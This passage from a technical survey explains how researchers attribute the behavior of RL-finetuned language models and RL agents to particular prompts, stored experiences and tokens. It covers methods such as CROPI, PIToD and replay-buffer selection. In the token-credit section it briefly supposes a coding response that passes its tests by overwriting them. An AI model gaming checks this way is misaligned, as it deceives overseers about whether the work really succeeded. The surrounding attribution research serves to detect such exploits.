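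For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each gradient has 1.5 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, storing the gradients of 47,000 prompts would take about 140 terabytes. CROPI therefore compresses each gradient with a random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter vector. In theory, this approximately preserves the inner products between gradients.

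In practice, projecting the full gradients failed to preserve which ones were most similar. For each of 50 prompts, Zhu and colleagues compared the 10 percent of gradients most similar to that prompt's before and after projection. Only about 13 percent matched, close to chance. When they randomly dropped 90 percent of the entries before projecting, the match rose to nearly 80 percent, and a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. They suggest that 16-bit arithmetic introduces rounding errors, which the projection amplifies, and that using fewer entries lets in less of this noise, but they haven't confirmed this. The training runs kept only 1 percent of the entries.

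### What CROPI's selection achieved

CROPI trains in phases, usually of 200 steps. At the start of each phase, it scores the prompts against the average gradient of a small validation set, selects the top 10 percent, and trains on those with GRPO. With several validation sets, it ranks the prompts for each set and adds up the reciprocals of each prompt's ranks. This favors prompts that rank very high on one set over prompts that rank fairly high on several. For example, a prompt that ranks 1st on one set and 1,000th on another gets 1.001, while one that ranks 3rd on both gets 0.667.

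The main experiment used 47,000 math problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to follow instructions. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks that supplied the validation problems:

| Training prompts | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 47,000 | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Random 10% in each phase | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Top 10%, scored once at the start | 68.6% | 68.7% |
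| Top 10%, scored again in each phase (CROPI) | 69.5% | 70.3% |

CROPI reached the same accuracy as training on the full list in 2.66 times fewer steps. Each phase took 1.2 hours for selection and 5.2 hours for training, so the speedup in elapsed time was about 2.2 times. The advantage is mainly speed. When Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 steps, CROPI's best accuracy was 71.1 percent, at step 1,130, and ordinary GRPO's was 70.2 percent, at step 1,790. On a different set of benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.6 percent after 600 steps with CROPI and 57.4 percent without it.

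The speedup doesn't account for all the computation CROPI needs. The reported selection time covers computing, projecting and comparing gradients, but seems to leave out generating the initial responses to all 47,000 problems. With eight responses per problem, as in training, that is as much generation as 367 training steps. Other runs from the same starting model could reuse those responses. CROPI also used information that ordinary GRPO didn't, because its validation problems came from the same benchmarks as the final test, although the reported accuracy excludes those problems.

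The selected prompts changed considerably during training. Over 800 steps, the starting model's average solve rate on the 100 prompts that scored highest for MATH at each stage fell from 0.75 to about 0.53, while the current model's rose from 0.75 to 0.87. CROPI was choosing problems that were harder for the starting model but that the current model had mostly learned to solve. A prompt's score therefore applies to a particular model at a particular stage of training.

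### Unscored prompts and old responses

CROPI cannot score a prompt if the starting model's responses to it are all correct or all wrong, because there is then no gradient to compare. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts got a score.

Early in training, the exclusion does little harm. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) found that training changed a prompt's average reward less when the starting model's rewards for it varied little. The exclusion can do more harm later, because CROPI never replaces the starting model's responses. A problem that the starting model always failed still has no score at step 800, even if the current model solves it half the time and could learn a lot from it. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding correct responses from elsewhere or reusing those generated during training.

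For the prompts with a score, they offer no theoretical analysis of the error from old responses, but they measured it after 200 steps. They compared gradients from old and fresh responses on 50 problems that both the starting model and the current one sometimes solved, and the cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of them. The two kinds of gradient agreed much less on rankings, matching only 28.8 percent of the time for the top 10 percent of most similar prompts. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the fresh estimates, since a handful of responses gives only a rough gradient. The test also came early in a 1,000-step run, and old responses become less representative as the policy changes.

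Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, object that a policy can develop behaviors that are absent from its old responses, and reweighting those responses can't recover them. Their method also ranks prompts by cosine similarity with a validation gradient, but it generates fresh responses in every selection round. They estimate that this adds about 65 percent to the computation, while CROPI's selection adds 23 percent to a phase's training time. They didn't test the two methods against each other, so it is unclear whether the fresh responses are worth the extra computation.

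Their experiments do show that the gradient's direction adds information beyond the solve rate. They replaced the rewards of half the training problems with coin flips. These problems appear to have a solve rate of about 50 percent, so a method that prefers problems of medium difficulty tends to select them. Corrupted problems made up 82 percent of that method's first selection, compared with 18 percent of GradAlign's. Coin-flip rewards don't depend on the response, so their gradient is noise and doesn't consistently align with the validation gradient. By step 100, however, corrupted problems made up 30 percent of GradAlign's selection.

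### Agreement with the rest of the training set

Some methods need no validation set because they compare each prompt with the other training prompts. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, RFT-Inf, in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*. It defines a prompt's importance as how much removing it would change the final training reward. To estimate this, RFT-Inf works back through the training steps and approximates the changes between neighboring steps to first order. The resulting score measures how well the prompt's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all training prompts. Tan and colleagues report that RFT-Inf improves reward and speeds up convergence.

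In simplified form, with learning rate $\eta_t$, prompt gradient $g_t(q)$ and average gradient $\bar g_t$ at step $t$, such a score is proportional to

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\bar g_t^{\top} g_t(q)$$

This is essentially a TracIn score with the average training reward as its target. The definition is about removing a prompt, but the formula has no term for how the other prompts would make up for its absence. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts teach algebra and 10 teach geometry. Prompts on the same subject share a gradient, and the two gradients are orthogonal and equally long. The average gradient is 0.9 in the algebra direction and 0.1 in the geometry direction, so each algebra prompt scores nine times as high as each geometry prompt. That ratio is correct for a single small step, because most of the training reward comes from algebra. Over a long run, however, 89 algebra prompts may teach algebra as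 well as 90, so losing a geometry prompt could matter more.

Yang and colleagues tested another method of this kind, LearnAlign, on a mixed list of problems, 12 percent of which came from an arithmetic game. The goal was to improve at that game. Game problems made up 47 percent of the first selection by LearnAlign, which relies on agreement within the training set, and 93 percent of the first selection by GradAlign, which uses the goal. After 50 steps, test accuracy was 10 percent with random selection, 28 percent with LearnAlign and 34 percent with GradAlign.

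*Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, considers a prompt's value for only one training step. Its method, DIEM, scores each prompt by the inner product of its gradient $g_i$ with the batch's summed gradient $G = \sum_j g_j$. It then chooses weights $w_i$ that maximize the weighted sum of the scores while keeping the length of the total update fixed.

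As written, this rule gives the ordinary update. The weighted sum of the scores equals the inner product of $G$ with the weighted update $\sum_i w_i g_i$. For updates of a given length, this inner product is largest when the update points in the direction of $G$, as the ordinary update does. Tan and colleagues report that DIEM beat GRPO by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points on average for four language models. Those gains must come from something outside the formula, such as an approximation in the code or chance differences between runs.

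*LIMR* (2025) uses no gradients at all. It trains on the full list first, records each prompt's average reward in every pass, and prefers prompts whose rewards follow the average learning curve. As *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) restates the formula, prompt $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1-\bar r^k)^2}$$

where $r_i^k$ is its reward in pass $k$ and $\bar r^k$ is the average over all prompts. Suppose the average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.6 over three passes. A prompt with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.98, one that the model always solves scores 0, and one that it never solves scores 0.22.

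Training on the 1,389 prompts that LIMR selected matched or exceeded training on all 8,523. But LIMR's score describes how the model's performance on a prompt changed during training, not what the prompt taught the model. A prompt could follow the average curve perfectly because other prompts taught the model to solve it. LIMR also requires a full training run before selection can begin. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, LIMR took 122 hours in total, while ordinary GRPO took 70.

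### When almost any prompt will do

Selection can go much further than it did in LIMR. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on a single problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight responses to each copy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on a list of 1,209 problems that included this one led to the same accuracy.

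The problem was ordinary, and the model could usually solve it before training. Another problem that worked well alone, about wind pressure on a sail, had a slightly inaccurate answer key (12.8 instead of about 12.7). Wang and colleagues tried other problems from the list, chosen from different topics and with high, medium and low variation in solve rate during training. Almost every one raised accuracy by 30 percentage points or more when used alone. The exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward.

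Much of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers. In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500, and 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained across six benchmarks, to something beyond format correction. They also found that a bonus for varied outputs, with no reward for correct answers, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27 points. For this model, much of a prompt's apparent value came from bringing out skills the model already had.

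A problem's value when used alone can differ greatly from its value as part of a larger set. Training on only the problem that matched the full list raised accuracy by 37.6 points. As one of 1,209 problems, it probably added almost nothing, because so many others could replace it. $V(q)$ measures a problem's value within the full list, so it would be small for nearly every problem on it. The gains from training on single problems can't be added up, since a few gains as large as 37.6 points would take accuracy above 100 percent. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a prompt's contribution over subsets of every size, but estimating it requires a training run for each subset sampled.

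The choice of prompts still mattered in CROPI's experiments, where its selections beat random ones by 2.2 points after 1,000 steps. The models' different starting points may explain why. CROPI's model began at 64 percent on its two target benchmarks and gained only 5 points from training on the full list. It had probably already learned the answer format, which almost any prompt could have taught, so its remaining gains would have depended more on the content of the problems.

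### Contaminated benchmarks

A prompt's value also depends on what the target function actually measures. The Qwen2.5 models used in many of these experiments may have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated this after Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, correct rewards steadily improved performance and inverted rewards quickly ruined it.

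*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training with such rewards greatly changed the same model's results on MATH-500 but had little or no effect on LiveMathBench, which it treats as free of leaked problems. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern of contamination, while LLaMA and OLMo models did not. If the target is accuracy on a memorized benchmark, a prompt can get a high score for helping the model recall answers.

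Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains from weak training signals. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded only the format and length of responses, and accuracy also rose on benchmarks released after the Qwen2.5 models. Wang and colleagues, using genuine rewards, found that training on one example also helped a Llama model. Still, the 37.6-point gain comes from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH500, where recall is a serious possibility. A target built from newly written problems would better show which prompts teach reasoning.

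### Traces of individual prompts

Training prompts can leave distinct traces in a model even when swapping one for another would not change its overall accuracy. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which prompts a model had trained on. There is no fixed answer text to look for, because the model wrote its own responses. Their method, DIBA, has the trained model and its starting checkpoint each answer a candidate prompt several times, then measures how much the success rate changed and how far the two models' token probabilities diverged.

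DIBA reached an AUC of about 0.8 when it had access to both models' weights and some labeled examples from the same kind of data, meaning that a randomly chosen training prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen outside prompt about 80 percent of the time. Detection still worked for some prompts the model never learned to solve, because its behavior on them had shifted. It was weakest for prompts the starting model already solved reliably, from which a model learns little under GRPO.

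Such a trace shows that training on a prompt changed how the model responds to it. It doesn't measure the effect on anything else, so it can't replace an influence score. An investigator with a released model but no training records could still use it to decide which prompts to examine, but would have to allow for many false matches.

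## Estimating the influence of experiences stored in a replay buffer

PPO and GRPO normally discard their episodes after one round. Off-policy agents instead store their *experiences* in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it for the rest of the run. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

Old experiences stay useful because of what the agent learns from them. It trains a second network, the Q-function, to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each sampled experience, training moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

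$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

The reward $r$ and next state $s'$ come from the buffer, but the current policy picks $a'$. The experience only has to record how the environment responded, so it can come from an older policy. The agent then adjusts its policy toward actions with high Q-values.

Since the buffer looks like a supervised dataset, the leave-one-out effect of an experience seems easy to define as the change that results from deleting it and training again. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from this definition in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*

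The definition leaves out the experience's effect on the rest of the buffer. As in fixed-rollout replay, deleting the experience in which the agent discovered an exploit leaves later uses of the exploit in place, so the retrained agent can still learn it.

Retraining also changes the order in which the agent sees the data. In the original run, the buffer starts empty and gains one experience per step. In the leave-one-out algorithm that Hiraoka and colleagues describe, the new agent samples from all the remaining experiences starting with its first update. It would therefore differ from the original agent even if no experiences had been removed.

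### How PIToD avoids retraining

Hiraoka and colleagues propose PIToD (Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout), which needs only one training run. It adapts turn-over dropout, a method that Kobayashi and colleagues developed for supervised learning in 2020:

1. Give each experience a random mask that marks about half of the network's units, and keep that mask for the whole run.
2. Whenever training uses the experience, switch off the unmarked units in both the policy and the Q-function, so that only the marked half learns from it.
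3. To estimate the experience's influence, switch off the marked half instead. Measure how well the other half performs and subtract the performance of the full network.

The other half is used in place of an agent that was never trained on the experience. The performance measure can be any quantity computed from the policy and Q-function, even a non-differentiable one.

The practical version is much coarser. A single experience had a negligible effect on performance, so Hiraoka and colleagues gave one mask to each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences. Masking individual units also made the agents learn poorly, so the researchers built the policy and the Q-function from 20 small networks each, with each mask switching whole networks on or off.

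An earlier version in *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023) limited the damage to learning by keeping 90 percent of the units for each experience. That leaves only 10 percent of the units to represent an agent without that experience.

PIToD is much faster than leave-one-out. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, it took about 39 hours, little longer than a single training run of about 37 hours. Hiraoka and colleagues estimated that leave-one-out would take 462 days. The 1.5 million experiences collected were divided into 300 groups, and leave-one-out would need a separate training run to remove each group.

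### What the held-out half has learned

The held-out half receives no gradient directly from the deleted group, but the group can still affect it. For example, one small network may predict values that are too high because of what it learned from the deleted group. If it and a network that never trained on the deleted group are later trained together on another group, training pushes the second network's predictions down to compensate.

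Hiraoka and colleagues prove that this kind of leakage doesn't occur if the half that trains on a group is influenced almost entirely by that group. This assumption is far from true in their experiments, because each of the 20 small networks trains on about 150 of the 300 groups.

The deleted group also affects the held-out half through the data, because the full policy, including the networks that learned from the group, collects all the new experiences. PIToD therefore shares the main limitation of deleting an item from the buffer. It also has to be part of training from the start, and its masks change how the agent learns, so its scores may not apply to an agent trained normally.

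### Testing the scores on the experience itself

To check accuracy, Hiraoka and colleagues measured *self-influence*, which is an experience's effect on predictions about that same experience. In value learning, the half that trained on an experience should have a smaller squared error on it than the other half. In policy learning, the trained half should choose an action with a higher estimated value. They counted how often each difference had the expected sign in four tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator:

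| Task | Value learning | Policy learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | over 90% | over 70% |
| Walker2d | over 90% | over 80% |
| Ant | over 90% | over 80% |
| Humanoid | over 90% | over 90% |

They compare these figures with a chance rate of 50 percent, but this is a weak test. Almost any network fits data it trained on better than data it didn't, so the right sign shows little more than that the masks work. The test doesn't measure the size of the effect or the experience's influence on the return. It also doesn't compare the scores with the results of actual retraining.

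Even 50 percent may be too low a baseline, because the trained half also supplies the target for both predictions. Suppose the correct value is 100 both before and after a step with a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the trained half overestimates every value by 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.9. The trained half predicts 110, an error of 0.1, while the other half predicts the correct value of 100, an error of 9.9. This would count as a success even if neither half had learned anything from the experience. Repeating the test with masks that don't belong to the experience would give a fairer baseline.

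As training went on, the experiences with the greatest self-influence in value learning were increasingly the oldest ones, a pattern that fits earlier research. This suggests that the Q-function was overfitting to experiences from the start of the run.

### Deleting harmful experiences

Hiraoka and colleagues also used PIToD to repair agents. They ran ten trials per task and examined the two with the lowest returns. At regular intervals, they tried removing each group of experiences by flipping its mask and kept the removal that gave the highest return. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, this raised the return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences showed the robot stumbling or falling. The return also rose substantially in Walker2d. In Ant and Humanoid, the same approach reduced errors in the estimated values.

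A threefold gain is useful whatever the explanation, but it doesn't show that the removed experiences caused the poor performance. By the end of a Hopper run there are 125 groups, so the procedure picks the best of 125 half-size policies. The best of 125 random halves might also beat the full policy, and the experiment didn't include that control. Testing all the candidates also took up to 3 million additional environment steps, twice as many as the longest training runs used.

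In a further experiment, the agent received 5,000 deliberately corrupted experiences, with rewards multiplied by −100, halfway through training on eight other control tasks. In seven of the tasks, these experiences had a strong self-influence in value learning, as expected from such extreme rewards. But PIToD also estimated that they made the Q-function more accurate, so an investigator using that score to look for harmful data would have kept them. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that this happened because the corrupted experiences interfered with learning from the others.

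### When the agent did not collect the data

Deleting an item has a clear meaning if the agent had no part in collecting the data. This is the case in *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data generated by other policies to estimate how well a policy would perform. Hospitals, for example, can't safely test a treatment policy just to see how well it works, but they have records of past treatment.

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, calculate exactly how such an estimate changes when one transition, their term for an experience, is missing. In their main method, the value of an action in a state is the average over similar transitions in the data. If $n$ transitions contribute to an average $\hat q$, removing one with value $y$ changes it by

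$$\frac{\hat q - y}{n-1}$$

In the earlier example of ten numbers that average 5, removing the 14 changes the average by (5 − 14)/9 = −1, while the classical influence formula gave −0.9. The full calculation also includes the effect of this change on all the other transitions whose values depend on that average.

They applied the method to 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Of the 6,863 transitions in the data, six each changed the estimated value of the policy by more than 5 percent. One of these, which changed it by 29 percent, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure that an intensive-care doctor judged to be a measurement error or a harmless brief dip. After the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's previous normal value, the transition no longer had a large influence. Another of the six had treatments recorded one time step too late.

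Two of their other findings apply more widely. When a rare sequence of transitions leads to a high reward, removing any one of them can have the same effect as removing the whole sequence, so the individual effects don't sum to the effect of removing them all. Influence also depends on the learning method as well as the data. When they evaluated one simulated cancer dataset with three estimators, each had a different set of five most influential patient histories.

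An investigator can ask which data led an offline agent, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset, to make a particular decision. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) group similar trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) into clusters, retrain the agent without each cluster, and check whether the decision changes. In a simple grid task, they found that people asked to explain an agent's decisions misidentified the factors behind them 30 percent of the time on average. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) could confirm only some of the original claims.

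Clusters of whole trajectories give coarse explanations. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) point out that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviors, so they attribute decisions to shorter segments instead.

### Replaying a language model's past responses

Language-model training is still mostly on-policy, but some newer methods save responses and train on them again. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores the model's correct answers to math problems in a buffer. Half of each training batch comes from problems in the buffer, with a preference for those the model solves about half the time. For each of these problems, the model trains on seven fresh responses and the stored response with the lowest entropy, meaning the one whose tokens the current model is least uncertain about.

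Solve rate and entropy serve as cheap substitutes for influence. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Stored problems | Stored responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | No replay | 45.3% |
| Random | Random | 46.1% |
| Random | Lowest entropy | 46.7% |
| Medium difficulty preferred | Random | 46.3% |
| Medium difficulty preferred | Highest entropy | 46.0% |
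| Medium difficulty preferred | Lowest entropy | 48.3% |

Replay alone added 0.8 points, and the two selection rules together added another 2.2. How training used the stored responses mattered even more. ExGRPO reweights their tokens so that the model learns more from those to which it assigns low probability. Without this reweighting, accuracy fell to 41.2 percent, below training with no replay. As with the cancer data, the value of a stored item depends on the learning method.

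Replay can also reinforce bad behavior, which Zhan and colleagues call a snowball effect. Their models sometimes added pointless code to math solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, another model judged the reasoning sound in 54.5 percent of correct answers with code and 64.7 percent of those without. The answers with code also had higher entropy, so Zhan and colleagues argue that replaying high-entropy responses spreads the behavior. The evidence is indirect because they didn't retrain without the responses that contained code. Choosing the highest-entropy responses also lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points compared with choosing at random.

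Deleting a suspicious response from the buffer would only prevent the model from training on it again. The response already changed the model when it was first used for training, and the changed model generated many of the responses now in the buffer.

Deletion can also change what the model learns from fresh responses. Suppose all seven fresh responses to a problem are wrong. ExGRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a correct stored response gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong response gets −0.125. Without a stored response, the group would provide no learning signal. But if the buffer holds another correct response to the problem, it takes the deleted one's place, and the effect may be small.

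*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park et al., 2026) describes a replay method that stores correct and incorrect responses, favors those with large advantages, and discards any older than 10 training steps. Each response keeps its original advantage, because updating it would require a new group of responses. For example, if only one of eight answers was correct, that answer's advantage was 2.65. If the model now solves the problem in two of eight attempts, a correct answer would have an advantage of only 1.73, but replay still uses 2.65. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose by 0.6 points for the two smaller models and 1.7 points for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. The largest model's results varied between runs by more than that gain.

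PIToD would be hard to apply here because it uses 20 small networks with 128 units per layer, and 20 copies of a large language model would require far too much computation. Gradient-based scores are more practical. TracIn can add a term each time training reuses a response. RL-IF's backward sweep would need a larger change, because it would have to carry a stored response's sampling effect back from the round that replays it to the round that generated it. The sweep would also miss changes in which responses the buffer selects, since a rule such as "lowest entropy" switches abruptly from one response to another.

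*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the choice of which past responses to replay as an open question.

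## Attributing a change to tokens within a response

After tracing an exploit to one response, an investigator may still have thousands of tokens to read, only a few of which carry out the exploit. Each token is a record, and the response's influence score is the sum of its records' scores, so the investigator can look at each token's contribution separately.

### Earning the reward and changing the model

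Researchers use *credit* to mean either a token's contribution to the reward or its gradient's effect on the model's later behavior. Suppose a coding response opens with "Great question!" and then passes its tests by overwriting them. The overwriting caused the reward, but the update also raises the probability of the opening phrase, so that phrase can influence the model even though it didn't contribute to the reward.

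GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish the tokens that earned the reward from the rest. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a source of noise. If the advantage were a sum of contributions from individual tokens, each token's gradient would be multiplied by its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens.

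Tokens with the same advantage can still differ in influence, because their gradients differ. Removing a token here means dropping its term from the loss while leaving the text unchanged, because deleting the token from the text would change the context of every token after it.

### One term per token

Let $h_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in a response of $L$ tokens. For one gradient step, the response's part of the GRPO gradient, without any KL penalty, is

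$$g = \frac{\hat A}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} m_t\,\rho_t\,h_t$$

where $m_t$ is 0 if clipping cancels the token's gradient and 1 otherwise. Multiplying by the target's gradient gives the response's first-order score, up to the learning rate and batch size:

$$\nabla f^\top g = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\hat A}{L}\, m_t\,\rho_t\,\nabla f^\top h_t$$

The advantage is the same in every term and $\rho_t$ is always positive, but $\nabla f^\top h_t$ can have either sign. If one token contributes +2.00 and 99 others contribute −0.02 each, the response scores only +0.02. A ranking of whole responses would put this one near the middle, even though it contains a token that strongly promoted the behavior.

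### Why confident tokens contribute little

A language model computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_w e^{z_w}$. The log-probability of the chosen token $y$ is therefore

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_w e^{z_w}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the chosen token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is $-p_v$. Together they give

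$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-p_y & \text{if } v = y\\ -p_v & \text{if } v \neq y\end{cases}$$

| Probability of the chosen token | Gradient on its own logit | Total on all other logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

With the same advantage, the gradient on the token's own logit is 80 times as large for the less likely token. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the network's inner layers. If no layer shrinks or amplifies signals without limit, the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1-p_y$. In the paper's measurements, the size of the gradient over all the model's parameters was also roughly proportional to $1-p_y$.

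Because some entries are negative, two tokens in the same response can offset each other's effects. Suppose the model assigns "so" and "but" a probability of 0.5 each in two nearly identical contexts, then writes "so" in the first and "but" in the second. The gradients on the two logits are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which add up to zero.

### Tokens that correct and incorrect responses share

Terms can also cancel between responses. Suppose one of four responses is correct, so its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, and all four begin with the same word. If the loss weights every token equally, the four terms for that word add up to zero at the first gradient step, even though each has its own score.

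Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, found that this kind of interaction is common. They measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates, and nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction from their advantage. The mismatch mostly disappeared when they trained on correct responses alone.

To first order, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is proportional to

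$$\hat A_j\,\lVert h_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j}\hat A_k\,h_j^\top h_k$$

The first term is the token's effect on itself, and the sum is the effect of all the other tokens in the batch. For the network's last layer alone, $h_j^\top h_k$ is the product of two similarities, one between the network's representations of the contexts and one between the logit gradients. For two occurrences of the same word with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the second factor is roughly $(1-p)(1-p')$, which is 0.64 if both are 0.2 and 0.0001 if both are 0.99. For different words, the second factor is usually close to zero.

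Cheng and colleagues checked this by dropping a chosen set of tokens from the loss for one update and comparing another token's log-probability with its value after the normal update. Including sets of randomly chosen tokens raised that log-probability in about 50 percent of cases, as expected by chance. Including sets of tokens that matched the measured token and that the model had predicted with low confidence raised it in 75 percent of cases, by an average of 0.03, which is an increase of about 3 percent in the token's probability. This measures influence directly, but only for sets of tokens and a single update, so it doesn't show how one token affects the finished model.

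Because of this cancellation, GRPO also partly separates useful tokens from useless ones, although it doesn't do so from any single response. Cheng and colleagues estimated a token's value by having the model finish the response many times with and without the token. Tokens that the update made more likely had higher values on average than tokens it made less likely, in both correct and incorrect responses.

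### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, removed a much larger set of tokens throughout training. They sorted tokens by entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. In a sample of math reasoning, over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.67. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", which set the direction of the argument. Low-entropy tokens were often word endings or pieces of code and formulas.

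They trained three Qwen3 base models on math problems with a variant of GRPO. In one version of each run, only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch contributed gradients. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks:

| Base model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 61.4% | 64.4% |
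| 32 billion parameters | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the smallest model on the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results than training it on all of them.

This is a form of resampled retraining, since each model generated its own responses. It measures how a class of tokens influences accuracy, but it can't divide the effect among individual tokens. It also doesn't show that the dropped tokens had no influence, because the remaining ones may have made up for them. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) matched ordinary GRPO with about half the tokens by training on each response only up to a random cutoff. The run on low-entropy tokens is better evidence that the two classes differ, because it used four times as many tokens and still did worse.

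### Unlikely tokens and clipping

Yang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and split its tokens into four groups by probability. Updating the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating it using those likely tokens themselves. In an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens with a positive advantage became more likely.

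These one-step experiments measure influence and show that unlikely tokens largely determine what happens to the likely ones. Yang and colleagues regard this as harmful interference. Leaving the likely tokens out of training made the results much worse, so their small gradients still matter. One remedy from Yang and colleagues multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token of probability 0.2 keeps 76 percent of its advantage and one of probability 0.99 keeps nearly all of it. This raised average accuracy on math problems by about one point. The gain shows that the weighting helps training, but it doesn't measure how much any token influenced the model.

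One study sorts tokens by the entropy of the model's distribution over all possible tokens at that position, and the other by the probability of the token that was sampled. Unlikely tokens often come from high-entropy positions, so the advice to train only on high-entropy tokens conflicts with the advice to limit the influence of unlikely ones.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) offers an explanation based on clipping. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch of responses, while Wang and colleagues made 16. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, for example from 0.2 to just over 0.24. A token that starts at 0.99 can never reach that limit, because its probability can rise by only about 1%. Clipping therefore removes more unlikely tokens as the updates on a batch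 accumulate. Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model are consistent with this explanation. Unlikely tokens had the larger gradients early on, and likely tokens dominated once the policy had moved further from the one that generated the batch.

The experiments also used different models and tasks, so the number of updates may not explain the whole disagreement. Even so, scores computed only at the start of a round will overstate the influence of unlikely tokens if many updates follow.

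### Penalties that hold back correct responses

An incorrect response usually contains many correct steps, and GRPO penalizes those too. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the correct responses in the same group. For each math question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update on eight responses, and recorded how the log-likelihood of the correct ones changed. It barely rose on some questions and fell on others. When they set all the negative advantages to zero, the log-likelihood rose several times as much on many of these questions.

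They then looked for the tokens responsible. To score a token in an incorrect response, they compared it with every token in the correct responses, multiplied the similarity of the contexts by the similarity of the prediction errors, and summed the products. This amounts to a first-order influence score computed from the last layer, with the likelihood of the correct responses as the target. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. An incorrect response listed the primes correctly but later omitted 29, and its highest-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belonged to valid steps.

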